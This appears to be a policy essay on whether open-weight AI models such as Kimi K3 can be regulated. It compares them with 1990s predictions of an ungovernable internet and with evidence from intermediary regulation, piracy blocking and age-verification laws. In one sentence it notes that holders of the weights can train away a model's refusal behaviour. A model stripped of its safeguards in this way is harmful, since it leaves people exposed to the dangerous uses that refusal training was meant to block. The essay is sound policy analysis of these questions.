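# What the failed prediction of an unregulable internet implies for governing open-weight AI models

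## The claim that released weights are beyond control

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers it learns in training. Several of the best-known AI companies keep the weights of their strongest models secret and sell access over the internet. Other developers publish theirs, and anyone can download, run and alter these open-weight models. In 2026 open-weight models from China came close to the best American systems, and officials in Washington discussed restricting them. Many commentators answered that no restriction could work, because a published file spreads everywhere and nobody can recall it.

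Writers in the 1990s similarly expected the internet to escape national law. Governments regulated it anyway, mostly by acting on companies within their reach, and accepted that some people would get around the rules. How far that experience applies to AI depends first on what a published model is and what its holder can do with it.

### What a download contains

A language model takes in text as numbers, combines them with its weights through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a probability for every word or piece of a word that might come next. Training gradually adjusts the weights until those predictions are good. The trained weights contain everything the model has learned and are stored as ordinary computer files. Standard software can run them on any machine with enough memory and processing power.

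The model at the centre of the 2026 dispute is Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI offered through its own service from 16 July and released as downloadable weights on 27 July. According to Moonshot AI's official description, *Kimi K3*, the model has 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are used for any given piece of text. Nearly all are four-bit numbers, which take half a byte each, so the weights should take up about 1.4 terabytes. Willison (2026) put the actual download at 1.56 terabytes, which fits on a consumer hard drive. Running the model is harder because the weights have to be held in the memory of specialised chips. The one Dell machine that the description lists as compatible is a data-centre server with Nvidia's B300 processors.

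Users of a closed model send requests to machines that the developer controls and never receive the model itself, so the developer can refuse a request, close an account or take the whole model offline. Stout (2026) noted in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that the developer can also see account creation, payment signals and patterns of queries long before a regulator could notice them. The developer can do none of this with a copy that someone else has downloaded. Anyone with the considerable computing resources required can run K3 "without interacting with its maker", as Interconnected put it on the day of the release.

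Released weights can still carry legal conditions. The licence published with Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* files lets the holder copy, modify, sell and further train the model. But a business that sells access to AI models, and whose corporate group takes in more than 20 million dollars over twelve months, needs a separate agreement before any commercial use. Very large products must display the name "Kimi K3". Purely internal use is exempt from both conditions. Such restrictions are one reason to say "open weight" and not "open source", and Willison gave Moonshot credit for using the first term. However, the restrictions are not technically enforced, so the files work just as well for someone who ignores them. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the effects of that training are stored in the weights, and a holder can remove them with further training.

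### The prediction of the 1990s

The most quoted version of the older prediction is "the Net interprets censorship as damage and routes around it." Writers usually credit it to John Gilmore, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an online civil liberties group. O'Toole (2021), in *Quote*, traced it to a September 1993 book by the critic Howard Rheingold, and *InformationWeek* and *Time* both printed it later that year. The attribution is slightly uncertain because, in a later message also titled *Quote*, O'Toole (2021) relayed Rheingold's statement that Gilmore had since denied being the source. Still, Gilmore's colleague John Perry Barlow quoted him in *Wired* in 1994, in a passage archived by Elon University, as saying that the network "treats censorship as a malfunction".

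The remark was originally about Usenet, a system of discussion groups in which many machines passed messages to one another. If the owner of one machine dropped a message, it reached the rest by another path. People soon applied the saying to the internet as a whole, where it fits less well, because internet routing goes around a machine that has failed but not around one that is working normally and blocks selected material.

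Barlow, another of the EFF's founders, turned the thought into a manifesto in February 1996, just after President Clinton signed a telecommunications act that, by Barlow's account, punished indecent words online with a $250,000 penalty. *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (Barlow, 1996) declared that the governments of the industrial world had no moral right to rule the network, nor "any methods of enforcement we have true reason to fear". Barlow argued that cyberspace lay outside their borders, that whatever a mind created there "can be reproduced and distributed infinitely at no cost", and that physical force could not keep order among people whose identities there had no bodies. He listed seven countries, including China and the United States, that were putting up what he called guard posts on the frontier, and he expected these to hold only for a short time.

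The *Declaration* seems to concede more than Barlow intended when it says that users would declare their virtual selves immune "even as we continue to consent to your rule over our bodies". Governments could still act against the people who used the network, and against the offices and bank accounts of the companies that ran it. Barlow did not change his mind. Twenty years later, in Wired's *It's Been 20 Years Since This Man Declared Cyberspace Independence*, he granted that lawsuits could destroy file-sharing companies such as Napster, but pointed to BitTorrent, which lets users pass files directly between their own computers and had thrived regardless. He also acknowledged that this resistance was not automatic and took work by activists like himself.

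Two lawyers made the scholarly case the same year. In *Law And Borders*, Johnson and Post (1996) argued that a global network made territorial law both unworkable and illegitimate. They considered it unworkable partly because too much traffic crossed borders for any authority to inspect, and American customs officials had already given up on material sent by modem. Location was also hard to establish. People often could not know where the other party to a transaction was, a determined user could reconfigure a connection to appear to be somewhere else, and Usenet groups had no central location at all. Efforts to control the flow across borders were therefore "likely to prove futile", at least in countries that hoped to take part in global commerce and so would not cut themselves off from the network.

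Johnson and Post's argument about legitimacy began with Minnesota's attorney general, who had claimed authority over a foreign gambling site because the state's residents could open it. They replied that, by this reasoning, Singapore or Iraq could regulate American companies too, and every website would be subject to every government at once. They proposed treating cyberspace as a separate place with its own law, made largely by its users, and asked governments to defer except where vital local interests were at stake. This is a serious argument, but it does not bear on whether control is possible, because a government may have ample power to regulate something it has little right to regulate.

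The practical argument rests on four premises: copying is free, borders do not matter, users are hard to identify, and there is no single operator whom a court could order to stop. All four had much truth in them in 1996, but the conclusion that the internet could not be regulated was still wrong. The legal scholar Jack Goldsmith explained why early on. A state can do a great deal by governing the people and companies on its own soil, and its rules can be effective even if they work imperfectly.

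### The same premises after Kimi K3

K3 revived the argument because it was both capable and downloadable. Moonshot's own test results placed it near the strongest public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at the time. Within days, the press reported talk of a ban on Chinese models. By November, however, officials were considering a disclosure requirement instead of new restrictions, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The case against a ban drew on each of the old premises.

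The claim that copying is free applies to weights with little adjustment. Stout called weights "infinitely replicable at nearly zero marginal cost" and thought them a far worse target for export controls than machinery. A terabyte and a half of weights is slow to download, but copying it requires no manufacturing. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* added that mirrors and BitTorrent downloads make published weights hard to recall.

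National control looks even weaker when the developer is abroad. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) observed that American regulators "cannot directly control a Chinese lab's release". In a letter quoted in The Week's *AI*, a coalition of 200 smaller technology companies told the administration that restricting access to such models "wouldn't stop their proliferation" and would weaken American startups.

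Users of open-weight models are hard to identify for reasons that did not apply to the internet in 1996. A company can run the weights in a data centre with no outside connection, where, as Tom's Hardware noted, regulators have little means of seeing which model is in use. It can also compress the model or train it on its own data until it is hard to tell whether the result is still the original foreign model. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were widely used across the American economy and that much of that use was hard to track.

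K3 does not depend on a single operator, because the downloaded copies would keep running even if Moonshot shut down its service. On the day the weights were released, Willison counted seven providers already selling access to K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Seven commercial providers are harder to stop than one, but they are much easier to find than the scattered machines of Usenet.

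Commentators concluded from premises like these that open weights cannot be effectively regulated, as others had concluded about the internet in 1996. The researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that "you cannot effectively ban digital products, especially from bad actors". The reporter Tony Peng argued that published weights travel around the world in minutes, so an American ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers.

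*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026), an August article for the site Tech Policy Press, quotes Peng's words and replies to them. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, opposes a general ban on open models but wants safety tests for all capable models and a ban on those that fail. He argues that such a ban could be enforced because a person who wants a forbidden model has to download it from a platform like Hugging Face, the main website that stores and distributes models, or run it on servers rented from a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. American law reaches all of these. He expects that a banned model would survive underground, as stolen credit cards do, but that ordinary businesses would avoid it. He notes that governments also outlaw guns, copyright infringement and child pornography, knowing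 that some people will break the law.

MacCarthy overstates how much a user needs these companies. Users can get the file by torrent instead of from Hugging Face, and an organisation with its own servers does not need Amazon. The comparison with guns is also loose, because guns cannot be copied as easily as files, and his copyright example is closer. But he is right that a copy of K3 is useless without a machine to run it on, which talk of instant global copying leaves out. Few people own such a machine, and the companies that rent them out are large and well known. This matters less as models shrink, since a small enough model will run on a laptop. He also concedes that American law cannot easily reach offshore data centres, foreign developers or their customers. To address this, he proposes cooperating with China on a narrow set of dangers, using access to the American market as leverage.

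### Recall, access and futility

Part of the disagreement comes from running together three different claims.

- The **recall claim** holds that nobody can withdraw published weights from those who already have copies.
- The **access claim** holds that anyone who wants published weights can obtain and run them, whatever the law says.
- The **futility claim** holds that rules on open-weight models therefore cannot reduce harm.

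The claim that released weights cannot be recalled has the widest support. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in July 2026 that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". He still asked for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models before release, which makes more sense the more firmly one believes that release is final. He thought a ban on use by American businesses would be useless against cyberattacks and biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He may well be right, but it does not follow that other rules would be useless, or that this ban would be useless against other harms.

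The access claim is stronger and, for K3, false as stated, because most people could not run the model at home. They can rent a machine or pay a provider, but then their access depends on companies that a government may be able to regulate.

The recall claim can be true even when the futility claim is false. Suppose 100,000 people use an open-weight model to write fraudulent messages, and each does the same amount of harm. Ten thousand run their own copies, and the other 90,000 use inference providers, companies that run models on their own machines and sell access. A law then forbids providers to offer the model. The 10,000 keep their copies and nobody can take them away, so the recall claim is true. Of the 90,000, 20,000 find an illegal provider or set up a copy themselves, 30,000 switch to another model that serves them just as well, and 40,000 give up. Harm falls by 40 percent, so the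 futility claim is false. The access claim might still be true, if all 40,000 could have found a working copy with a weekend's effort but decided it wasn't worth the time.

If all 40,000 had also switched to the substitute, the law would have achieved nothing. And if one group among the original 10,000 was planning something far worse than fraud, a 40 percent fall in the number of users would be a poor measure of the remaining danger. Whether the futility claim holds therefore depends on how much trouble people will take, what else is available to them and how the harm is spread among them, none of which can be inferred from how easy it is to copy a file.

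Some of those who call open models uncontrollable also accept that particular measures could limit their use. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, called them "effectively ungovernable" in a post that onusoz (2026) reproduced. In the same post he predicted that official warnings about Chinese models, even poorly justified ones, could create enough legal risk to make every regulated enterprise avoid them. Sources told Axios, in *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), that purchasing rules and public pressure could have a similar effect without a ban. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that heavy regulation of open models would only have "slightly delayed the inevitable", yet he also describes the few months by which they trail closed ones as a natural buffer that gives society time to prepare. If those months are worth having, a rule that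 added to them would not be futile, though Lambert has other objections to such rules, including the loss to research and to defenders against cyberattacks.

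## How governments came to regulate the internet

In December 1995, two months before Barlow published his declaration, Bavaria's justice ministry threatened to prosecute CompuServe, an American company that sold internet access. CompuServe carried discussion groups containing material that broke German pornography law, and it had an office, staff and servers in Germany. It could not yet block the groups for its German customers alone, so it blocked them for customers everywhere. The groups survived on other machines, consistent with Gilmore's saying, but CompuServe's customers could no longer read them through its service.

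Governments have used the same method many times since. When a publisher abroad puts something online that a government wants to keep from its residents, the government cannot arrest the publisher, whose own country may consider the material lawful. It therefore looks for a company that the publisher or the residents depend on and that has employees, property or customers within its territory, and orders that company to stop carrying, listing or handling payments for the material. The company usually obeys, because refusing could lead to fines, put its staff at risk or lose it a market. Residents who take enough trouble can still reach the material by another route.

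### Acting on people and companies within reach

Goldsmith (1998), in *Against Cyberanarchy*, explained that a state can enforce its laws on its own only against people who are present or have assets in its territory. Tobago could pass a law that claimed to bind the whole world, but to enforce it against anyone else, it would need a foreign court to enforce its judgment or a foreign government to extradite the person. Courts are unlikely to enforce a foreign judgment that rests on an exorbitant claim of authority, and extradition treaties generally require that the act be a crime in both countries. This answers much of Johnson and Post's fear that every website would be subject to every government at once, since most people who publish online have no presence or property in the countries that object to what they publish.

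The same limits seem to favour a publisher who moves offshore. Goldsmith accepted that publishers could do so, but replied that a state can still act on what remains at home: the users who obtain illegal material, the access providers that carry it, the hardware and software that receive it, and the financial companies that handle payment. Such rules make the material harder to reach, but not impossible. Goldsmith thought it a mistake to demand more, since criminals also crack safes and fifteen-year-olds get into bars with fake IDs. He judged a rule by whether it made an activity difficult enough to bring it under acceptable control.

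That standard is sensible, but Goldsmith left open how far any given rule would raise costs and expected this to vary from case to case. His evidence in 1998 was indirect. Companies were lobbying hard against proposed rules on gambling, encryption and digital goods, which suggested they expected the rules to have some effect. He took no position on whether any of these rules was wise. He argued only that states could regulate the internet and had the jurisdiction to do it.

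### The French case against Yahoo

Yahoo, a Californian company, ran an auction site on which users sold Nazi memorabilia. Displaying such objects is an offence in France. In April 2000 the League Against Racism and Antisemitism sued Yahoo in Paris, and the French Union of Jewish Students joined the case. On 22 May Judge Jean-Jacques Gomez ordered Yahoo to block access to the auctions from France. Yahoo objected that it ran the site for Americans from American servers, that the First Amendment prevented enforcement of the order in the United States, and that no technology could do what he asked.

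Gomez rejected these objections in the County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000), issued on 20 November. Yahoo already showed advertisements in French to visitors who connected from France. Gomez inferred that the company knew it was addressing French users and had some means of identifying them.

Three experts, Vinton Cerf, Ben Laurie and François Wallon, estimated that Yahoo could identify 70 percent of French users. Every computer online uses a numerical address, and access providers assign these from blocks that often reveal the country. The French providers' association told the experts that 20.57 percent of its members' connections used addresses that did not look French, which left about 79 percent that did. A survey had found that those members served 87 percent of people who went online from home, and 87 percent of 79 percent is about 69 percent. Many of the users Yahoo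 could not identify had international providers such as AOL, whose French customers appeared to be in Virginia. Some used services to hide their addresses.

Laurie and Wallon proposed that Yahoo ask visitors with ambiguous addresses to declare their nationality, for instance when they searched for the word "Nazi". They thought the two methods together would catch nearly 90 percent. Cerf objected that people could lie, that many would consider the question an invasion of privacy, and that anyone who deleted the file storing their answer would be asked again on every visit. Gomez added a check that avoided the problem. A buyer can disguise a computer's location but has to give a real address for the parcel, so Yahoo could refuse to let sellers deliver to France. This check works for goods such as medals and uniforms, but not for downloaded files, because they need no delivery address.

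Gomez gave Yahoo three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs (about 15,000 euros) for each day of delay. Yahoo did not appeal. In December it asked a federal court in California to declare the French orders unenforceable in the United States, and in 2001 the court did so on First Amendment grounds. But early that year Yahoo had already banned from its auctions, for all customers, items that promoted or glorified hateful groups. It maintained that it had done so for its own reasons.

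According to the Ninth Circuit's *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme* (2006), the new policy ended much, but not all, of what the French orders prohibited. The lower court had found a copy of *Mein Kampf* still on sale, along with stamps and coins bearing swastikas. The appeals court dismissed Yahoo's suit without deciding the constitutional question. Six of its eleven judges favored dismissal, three because they thought the suit premature and three because they thought California had no jurisdiction over the French groups. No French court had imposed a penalty by then. The French groups promised not to seek one while Yahoo kept up its current level of compliance, but they refused to give up the right to do so.

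The timing suggests that the order played a part in Yahoo's change of policy, although nobody outside the company can be sure. Either way, France got much of what it wanted from Yahoo even though American courts had refused to help. Americans also lost access to auctions that were legal in the United States, the kind of spillover Johnson and Post had warned about.

### Software as a form of regulation

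Gomez could make his order only because Yahoo had software that sorted visitors by country, which it used to sell advertising. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig had built a theory around such facts in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), which argued that four things constrain what people do: law, social norms, prices, and what he called architecture, the way a place is built. On the internet the architecture is software, or code, such as a password page that keeps strangers out whether or not any law forbids them to enter.

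Lessig concluded that the internet was hard to regulate because of its design, which could change. The early network revealed little about who or where its users were because its designers had not needed that information. Companies could add software that supplied it, and governments could require them to. Goldsmith likewise expected filtering and identification tools to spread for commercial reasons, because merchants wanted to know who their customers were and parents wanted to restrict what their children saw.

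Lessig also saw that governments gain less by regulating open-source software than by regulating a product that only its maker can alter. If users can read and change a program, they can remove a control that a government made its developer add. The same is true of open-weight models, because people who have the weights can train away refusals.

### What each company can see and stop

In *Internet Points of Control*, Zittrain (2003) followed a piece of data across the network and asked where a government could stop it. The data leaves its source, passes through the source's access provider, the networks in the middle and the recipient's access provider, and arrives at the recipient's computer.

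The person or company at the source has the most direct control and usually the clearest legal responsibility, but may be anonymous, abroad or one of many people doing the same thing. The source's provider can disconnect or identify its customer, but the provider may also be abroad, and a rejected customer can move to a more obscure provider, as senders of spam did. Governments can prosecute recipients only one by one, and in the United States they required filtering software mainly on computers in schools and libraries that took federal money.

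Zittrain thought the recipient's access provider was the most neglected point of control and a promising one. Access providers are local by nature, so a government can reach their equipment and assets. The American market was also concentrated. In 2000, ten companies took more than 66 percent of its revenue, and many smaller providers resold those companies' services. China and Saudi Arabia already filtered the internet through access providers, though far from perfectly.

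Pennsylvania tried something similar in 2002, with a law that let its attorney general obtain court orders requiring providers to block child pornography within five business days. WorldCom, a large provider, refused an informal request and then received an order covering five online locations. Some had already gone offline at the source, and WorldCom blocked two others for all its subscribers, saying it could not single out Pennsylvanians, just as CompuServe had been unable to single out Germans. A federal court later struck the law down, as beSpacific's *Regulating Internet Content* noted.

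*The Move to the Middle* (Palfrey and Rogoyski, 2006) already described the shift towards companies in the middle as the main trend in internet regulation. These companies differ in what they know and in what they can prevent.

| Intermediary | What it can see | What it can stop | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | The files it stores and the account that posted them | Access to its copy, for every visitor | The publisher moves to another host, perhaps abroad |
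| Access provider | Its subscribers and the addresses they connect to, but not the content of encrypted traffic | Its subscribers' direct connections to listed addresses | The material stays online, and subscribers can connect through a relay elsewhere |
| Search engine | Search terms and the pages it has indexed | The appearance of a page in its results | Anyone who knows the address can still visit |
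| Bank or card company | Who pays whom, and how much, but often not exactly what for | Payments to a named seller | Free material and other forms of payment |
| App store | The app, its developer and the accounts that install it | New installations and updates through the store | Existing copies stay on phones, and some users install from elsewhere |

A hosting company comes closest to removing the material itself, while the other companies mostly make it harder to find, reach or profit from. A bank has much more power over a casino than over someone who gives files away. Model weights are usually free to download, so payment companies matter much less to their publisher than to a business that charges for running them.

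### Who should carry the duty

A company's ability to stop something does not mean the law should require it to, and American law was long reluctant to impose such requirements. A 1996 statute shields online services from most liability under state law for what their users post. Spier and Van Loo recount in *Foundations for Platform Liability* that courts and legislators feared liability would slow innovation and assumed platforms had commercial reasons to police themselves.

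Courts had mostly asked how deeply an intermediary was involved in its users' wrongdoing. In *The promise of Internet intermediary liability*, Mann and Belzley (2005) proposed asking instead who could prevent the harm most cheaply, whom economists call the "least cost avoider". Suppose a foreign casino illegally takes bets from thousands of people. The police could trace each gambler, at great expense, or a few card companies could refuse to pay the casino. On this view, it may be right to require the card companies to act even though they have done nothing wrong.

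Mann and Belzley gave three reasons why the internet made intermediaries more likely to be the cheapest place to enforce the law. Companies behind large classes of transactions were easier to identify, they could monitor those transactions more cheaply, and anonymous users were harder to pursue. The law could make an intermediary pay damages or remove material after a proper notice, or forbid it to deal with parties on an official list. Mann and Belzley thought payment companies especially suitable because there were so few that an illegal seller could not easily find another. They were less hopeful where people exchanged files directly, and saw little to gain from liability for viruses, spam and hacking, which intermediaries already had strong commercial reasons to fight. MacCarthy's plan for open-weight models follows similar reasoning in placing the burden on hosting sites and cloud companies.

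Holding access providers liable for their users' unlawful messages can prevent harm, but it can also hurt innocent people. Hamdani, in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?*, warned that full liability would lead providers to censor too much, because their incentives differ from their users'. A provider gains almost nothing from carrying one customer's controversial but lawful message. If it must pay damages whenever it mistakes an unlawful message for a lawful one, it is safer removing both kinds. Palfrey and Rogoyski added that companies may block more than the state requires, and that users have fewer safeguards against a private company than against a government.

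Mann and Belzley accepted that these costs count and left policymakers to weigh them against the harm. The same test can give very different results for different subjects. Rosenzweig (2024), in *Content Moderation and the Least Cost Avoider*, applied it to harmful social media posts and assigned significant responsibility to actors other than the platforms. The principle is useful mainly because it makes people compare intermediaries, but it does not guarantee that any of them is a good choice.

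### The TikTok law

A government may also have an effective rule and decline to enforce it. In April 2024 Congress passed a law aimed at TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Unless ByteDance sold TikTok's American business, the law would ban app stores and hosting companies from distributing, maintaining or updating the app in the United States from 19 January 2025. Using the app would remain legal. Companies that broke the ban could be fined up to $5,000 per user, a theoretical maximum of about $850 billion given TikTok's roughly 170 million American users.

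The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025. The next evening TikTok shut down its American service, and Apple and Google removed the app from their stores. President-elect Donald Trump promised to delay the ban, and TikTok came back within a day. On 20 January he ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, and he later extended the pause several times. Apple and Google nevertheless did not restore the app until 13 February, after the attorney general assured them they would face no penalties. ByteDance gave up majority control of the American business only in January 2026.

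The law banning TikTok worked before anyone had enforced it, and two of the world's largest companies kept obeying it for more than three weeks after the president told his officials not to enforce it. The ban lapsed because the president did not want it, so TikTok's survival does not prove that governments cannot control software. TikTok was an easy target, however, because the app is useless without the company's servers, whereas a downloaded model will run on any suitable machine.

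### Post's reply

Goldsmith had called online dealings "functionally identical" to those by mail, telephone or smoke signal, and concluded that established legal principles could govern them. Post (2002), in *Against “Against Cyberanarchy”*, replied that those principles were recent. Under settled law in 1900, California could not regulate acts outside its borders. A lawyer of the time could have argued that the telegraph changed nothing because it did the same job as a letter. The law changed anyway, and Goldsmith himself attributed the change partly to new transport and communications.

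Post's main argument was that a rule that is reasonable for one act can be absurd when applied to millions, and he took a copyright case as proof. American law held anyone who copied a protected work without permission liable, even if they did so unknowingly. In 1995 a critic of the Church of Scientology posted its founder's writings to Usenet through Netcom, an access provider whose machines copied every message automatically. Under the settled rule, Netcom had broken the law, and so had the operator of every other Usenet machine that passed the message on. Judge Ronald Whyte refused to hold Netcom directly liable, because the same reasoning would have made countless operators liable merely for running the system.

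Post then turned to the principle that a state may regulate foreign acts with substantial effects at home. He asked readers to imagine a map marking every event that affects Singapore. In 1450 nearly all the marks would have been in or around Singapore, and in 1950 they would still have clustered there. A map of online events in 2002 would show them scattered over the whole world. Post argued that the principle made sense when it applied to the occasional bullet fired across a border, but that it would now cover almost everything and subject each website to laws from dozens or hundreds of countries, none of which its owner had consented to.

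The limits on enforcement that Goldsmith described solve this problem for someone running a small website at home whom Singapore cannot punish. They helped Yahoo much less, because it had subsidiaries in several countries and could not ignore their courts. The companies most useful to regulators are thus also the most exposed to conflicting laws. Post was right that this is a serious problem, but it concerns fairness and consistency and does not show that regulation is ineffective. Holland (2005), in *The Failure of the Rule of Law in Cyberspace*, thought that Johnson and Post had fatally weakened their case with untenable claims, but he shared their unease and argued that territorial control of the internet does not conform to the rule of law.

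Congress's response to the Netcom case also suggests that legislators can repair a rule that does not scale. In 1998 it exempted companies from damages for copyright infringement when they merely carry data. It offered similar protection to companies that store material, provided that they promptly remove it after a proper notice, which gave copyright owners a procedure for getting material taken down.

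Much of what writers observed in the 1990s remained true. Copying stayed almost free, determined users could still disguise where they were, and one country's rules changed what people elsewhere could see. Barlow, Johnson and Post were wrong to expect these facts to defeat regulation. Unlike Usenet's operators, most people signed up with an access provider, found things through a search engine and paid by card, relying on a company at each step.

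The prediction held up best where users did not need an intermediary company. In *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (2006), Zittrain observed that the newest file-sharing programs often had no central site that anyone could sue or shut down. He expected pressure to shift to the software's developers, who might have to write programs that they could recall or modify after users had obtained them. Developers of open-weight models cannot do this once users have downloaded the weights.

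## How partial enforcement changes behaviour

An order to a company closes only the routes that run through that company, so there is nearly always a way around rules enforced like this. The rules may still change what most people do. Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, gave the example of shops that sell pornography. A child can put on a moustache or walk on stilts, but disguises cost money and fool few shopkeepers, so the rules keep pornography from children "in the main, not everywhere; hard, not impossible". Lessig did not expect this to happen automatically on the internet, because a website in 1999 had no easy way to tell a child from an adult.

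In *Zoning Speech on the Internet*, Lessig and Resnick (1999) applied the same standard to location. They considered a table matching IP addresses to places, so that a website could check where a visitor was before showing something illegal there. People could evade this check by connecting through a relay, but Lessig and Resnick thought the table might still separate strict jurisdictions from lenient ones well enough.

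Like Goldsmith, these writers argued that imperfect rules could work, but they had little data on how well. Economists and computer scientists have since measured the effects of many such rules and found that they range from large to almost zero.

### A simple model

Let *a* be the share of users who meet the barrier. Let *v* be the share of those who circumvent it, which means getting the blocked thing by another route, and *d* the share who are displaced, which means moving to a substitute that the rule does not cover. The others who meet the barrier give up. If everyone used the thing equally beforehand, then

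remaining use = (1 − a) + a(v + d)

With the invented figures a = 0.9, v = 0.1 and d = 0.3, ten percent of users never meet the barrier. Of the other 90 percent, a tenth circumvent it and three tenths find a substitute, which adds 9 and 27 percentage points. The total is 46 percent of the original use, so the rule cuts use by more than half even though anyone determined can get around it. In the earlier example of 100,000 people writing fraudulent messages, a = 0.9, v = 2/9 and d = 1/3, so 60 percent of the original use remains.

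The reduction in use equals *a*(1 − *v* − *d*), so a low value of either factor makes it small. If easier circumvention raises *v* to 0.6, the rule in the first example leaves 91 percent of the original use. If the rule covers only half the market, it can never remove more than half the use, however hard it is to evade.

In this model, *d* should count only substitutes that do the same harm. A film pirate who moves to Netflix has found a substitute, but the law has succeeded. The three shares can also change over time, as users learn new routes or the authorities lose interest. The model treats all users as equally harmful, so it is badly wrong if a few evaders can cause most of the damage.

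### Blocking pirate sites in Britain

British courts ordered the country's six main internet providers, which served 98 percent of the market, to block pirate sites. The providers blocked The Pirate Bay, then the most popular, in 2012, another 19 sites in November 2013 and 53 more in November 2014. The films stayed online, and users could still reach the blocked sites through a virtual private network (VPN), which relays a connection through another place, or use pirate sites that were not blocked.

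*The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) studied these three waves using data from a company that pays people to let it record their browsing. The blocks applied to the whole country, so the researchers had no unaffected group and instead compared people by how often they had used the sites beforehand. Any effect of the blocks should be largest among the heaviest users, because they lost the most access. For 2014 the researchers had records of 24,620 individuals, but for the two earlier waves the company released only monthly totals for ten groups of users.

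The Pirate Bay block cut visits to the site by 80 to 95 percent, depending on the group, but its users turned to other sites. In the group that had used it most, average monthly visits to other torrent sites rose from 80 to 103. VPN use also rose, and legal services made no lasting gains.

After the 2013 block, heavier users of the 19 sites turned to VPNs more, but they also used paid streaming more and cyberlockers (sites that store pirated files) less. After the 2014 block, visits to the 53 sites fell by 88 percent, and their heaviest users also cut back on pirate sites that remained open. Affected users increased their use of paid legal services by 7 to 12 percent, and some apparently subscribed to one for the first time.

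Danaher and colleagues explain the difference by how hard it is to find a replacement. Most users of a single blocked site already know another. When 53 sites are blocked at once, users have to find an unfamiliar one, learn to use it and risk infecting their computers, so Netflix starts to seem easier. Danaher and colleagues also suggest that a large block may convince people that the authorities are serious.

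Legal streaming, as well as the number of sites, changed between 2012 and 2014. Netflix had opened in Britain only in January 2012, so streaming was a much better substitute for piracy by the third wave. Heavy users had also begun to cut back slightly before the block, so the estimated fall in visits to unblocked pirate sites is uncertain, and Danaher and colleagues make no claim about its size. A 12 percent rise in legal viewing does not mean that piracy fell by 12 percent. The 122 heaviest users averaged 3.2 visits a month to paid services after the 2014 block, up from 1.0, and still made 62 visits to unblocked pirate sites. In an earlier version of the paper, Danaher, Smith and Telang (2018) disclosed that the research centre behind the work received unrestricted gifts from the American film industry, and said that they worked without outside editorial control.

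The comparison suggests that banning only Kimi K3 would resemble the Pirate Bay order if another open-weight model did similar work and was as easy to download. A rule covering every open-weight model above some level of ability would be closer to the 2014 block.

Earlier studies of piracy, which Danaher and colleagues review, suggest that it also matters whether an action removes the files or only a convenient way to find them.

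| Action | What it removed | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Closure of Kino.to, a German site that linked to films | Links to files stored elsewhere | No rise in legal viewing, and new link sites took its place |
| Dutch providers' block of The Pirate Bay | One route to the files | No lasting fall in piracy |
| Closure of Megaupload, a file host | More than 25 petabytes of mostly pirated files | Digital revenue from Hollywood films up 6.5 to 8.5 percent |
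| Takedown notices for pirated e-books | Copies and search listings | Sales of the affected titles up 15 percent |
| Swedish law that made it easier to take pirates to court | Nothing directly | Music sales up 36 percent for six months, then back to normal as enforcement slackened |

Megaupload was hard to replace because somebody would have had to upload its enormous library again. A single AI model is far easier to restore. Megaupload held about 16,000 times as much data as K3's download, and anyone who kept a copy of K3 can put it back online.

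### Age checks on pornography sites

Since January 2023, 25 American states have required pornography websites to verify that visitors are adults, usually by checking an identity document or card details. The laws are a good test of partial enforcement because the largest sites responded differently. Pornhub, the most popular, blocked everyone in most of these states. XVideos and XNXX, which share a Czech parent company, ignored the laws.

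*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2025) used Google search data to compare states that passed age-verification laws with a weighted mix of states that had not, and repeated the analysis under many different assumptions. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the main site that complied had fallen by 51 percent. Searches for the main site that did not comply had risen by 48.1 percent, and searches for VPNs by 23.6 percent. The Phoenix Center, an American think tank, found in a similar analysis that the rise in VPN searches lasted about 20 weeks, while the rise in searches for "free porn" showed no sign of fading.

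The 48.1 and 51 percent figures have different baselines, so subtracting one from the other does not show that the laws did almost nothing. Lang and colleagues think that total consumption probably fell. Searches are also only a rough guide to use. Someone who looks up VPNs may never install one. If they do, their searches disappear from the state's figures, because Google infers location from the IP address.

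Brown, Davis and Pope avoided most of these problems in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (2026) by using browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 people. The tracking software runs on each panel member's own computer or phone, and the tracking company knows where that person lives, so the software records a visit made through a VPN like any other. Brown and colleagues compared states where Pornhub had closed with states where it was still open, from sixteen weeks before each closure to eight weeks after.

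Time on Pornhub fell by 54 percent, but time on all adult sites together fell by only 8 percent. To see where the time went, Brown and colleagues divided the 25 largest sites into those that restricted access and those that did not. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on these sites, about 50 were already on sites that ignored the law. Another 30 stayed on restricted sites, mostly through VPNs, 10 moved from restricted sites to unrestricted ones, and 10 were no longer spent on any of these sites.

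These figures fit the formula if it counts hours instead of users. People faced the barrier for 51 percent of hours (a = 0.51). They kept 59 percent of those hours by circumventing the barrier and moved 21 percent to other sites, so remaining use was 0.49 + 0.51 × 0.80, or about 90 percent. The largest part of that use was the 49 percent of hours that the laws did not reach in practice.

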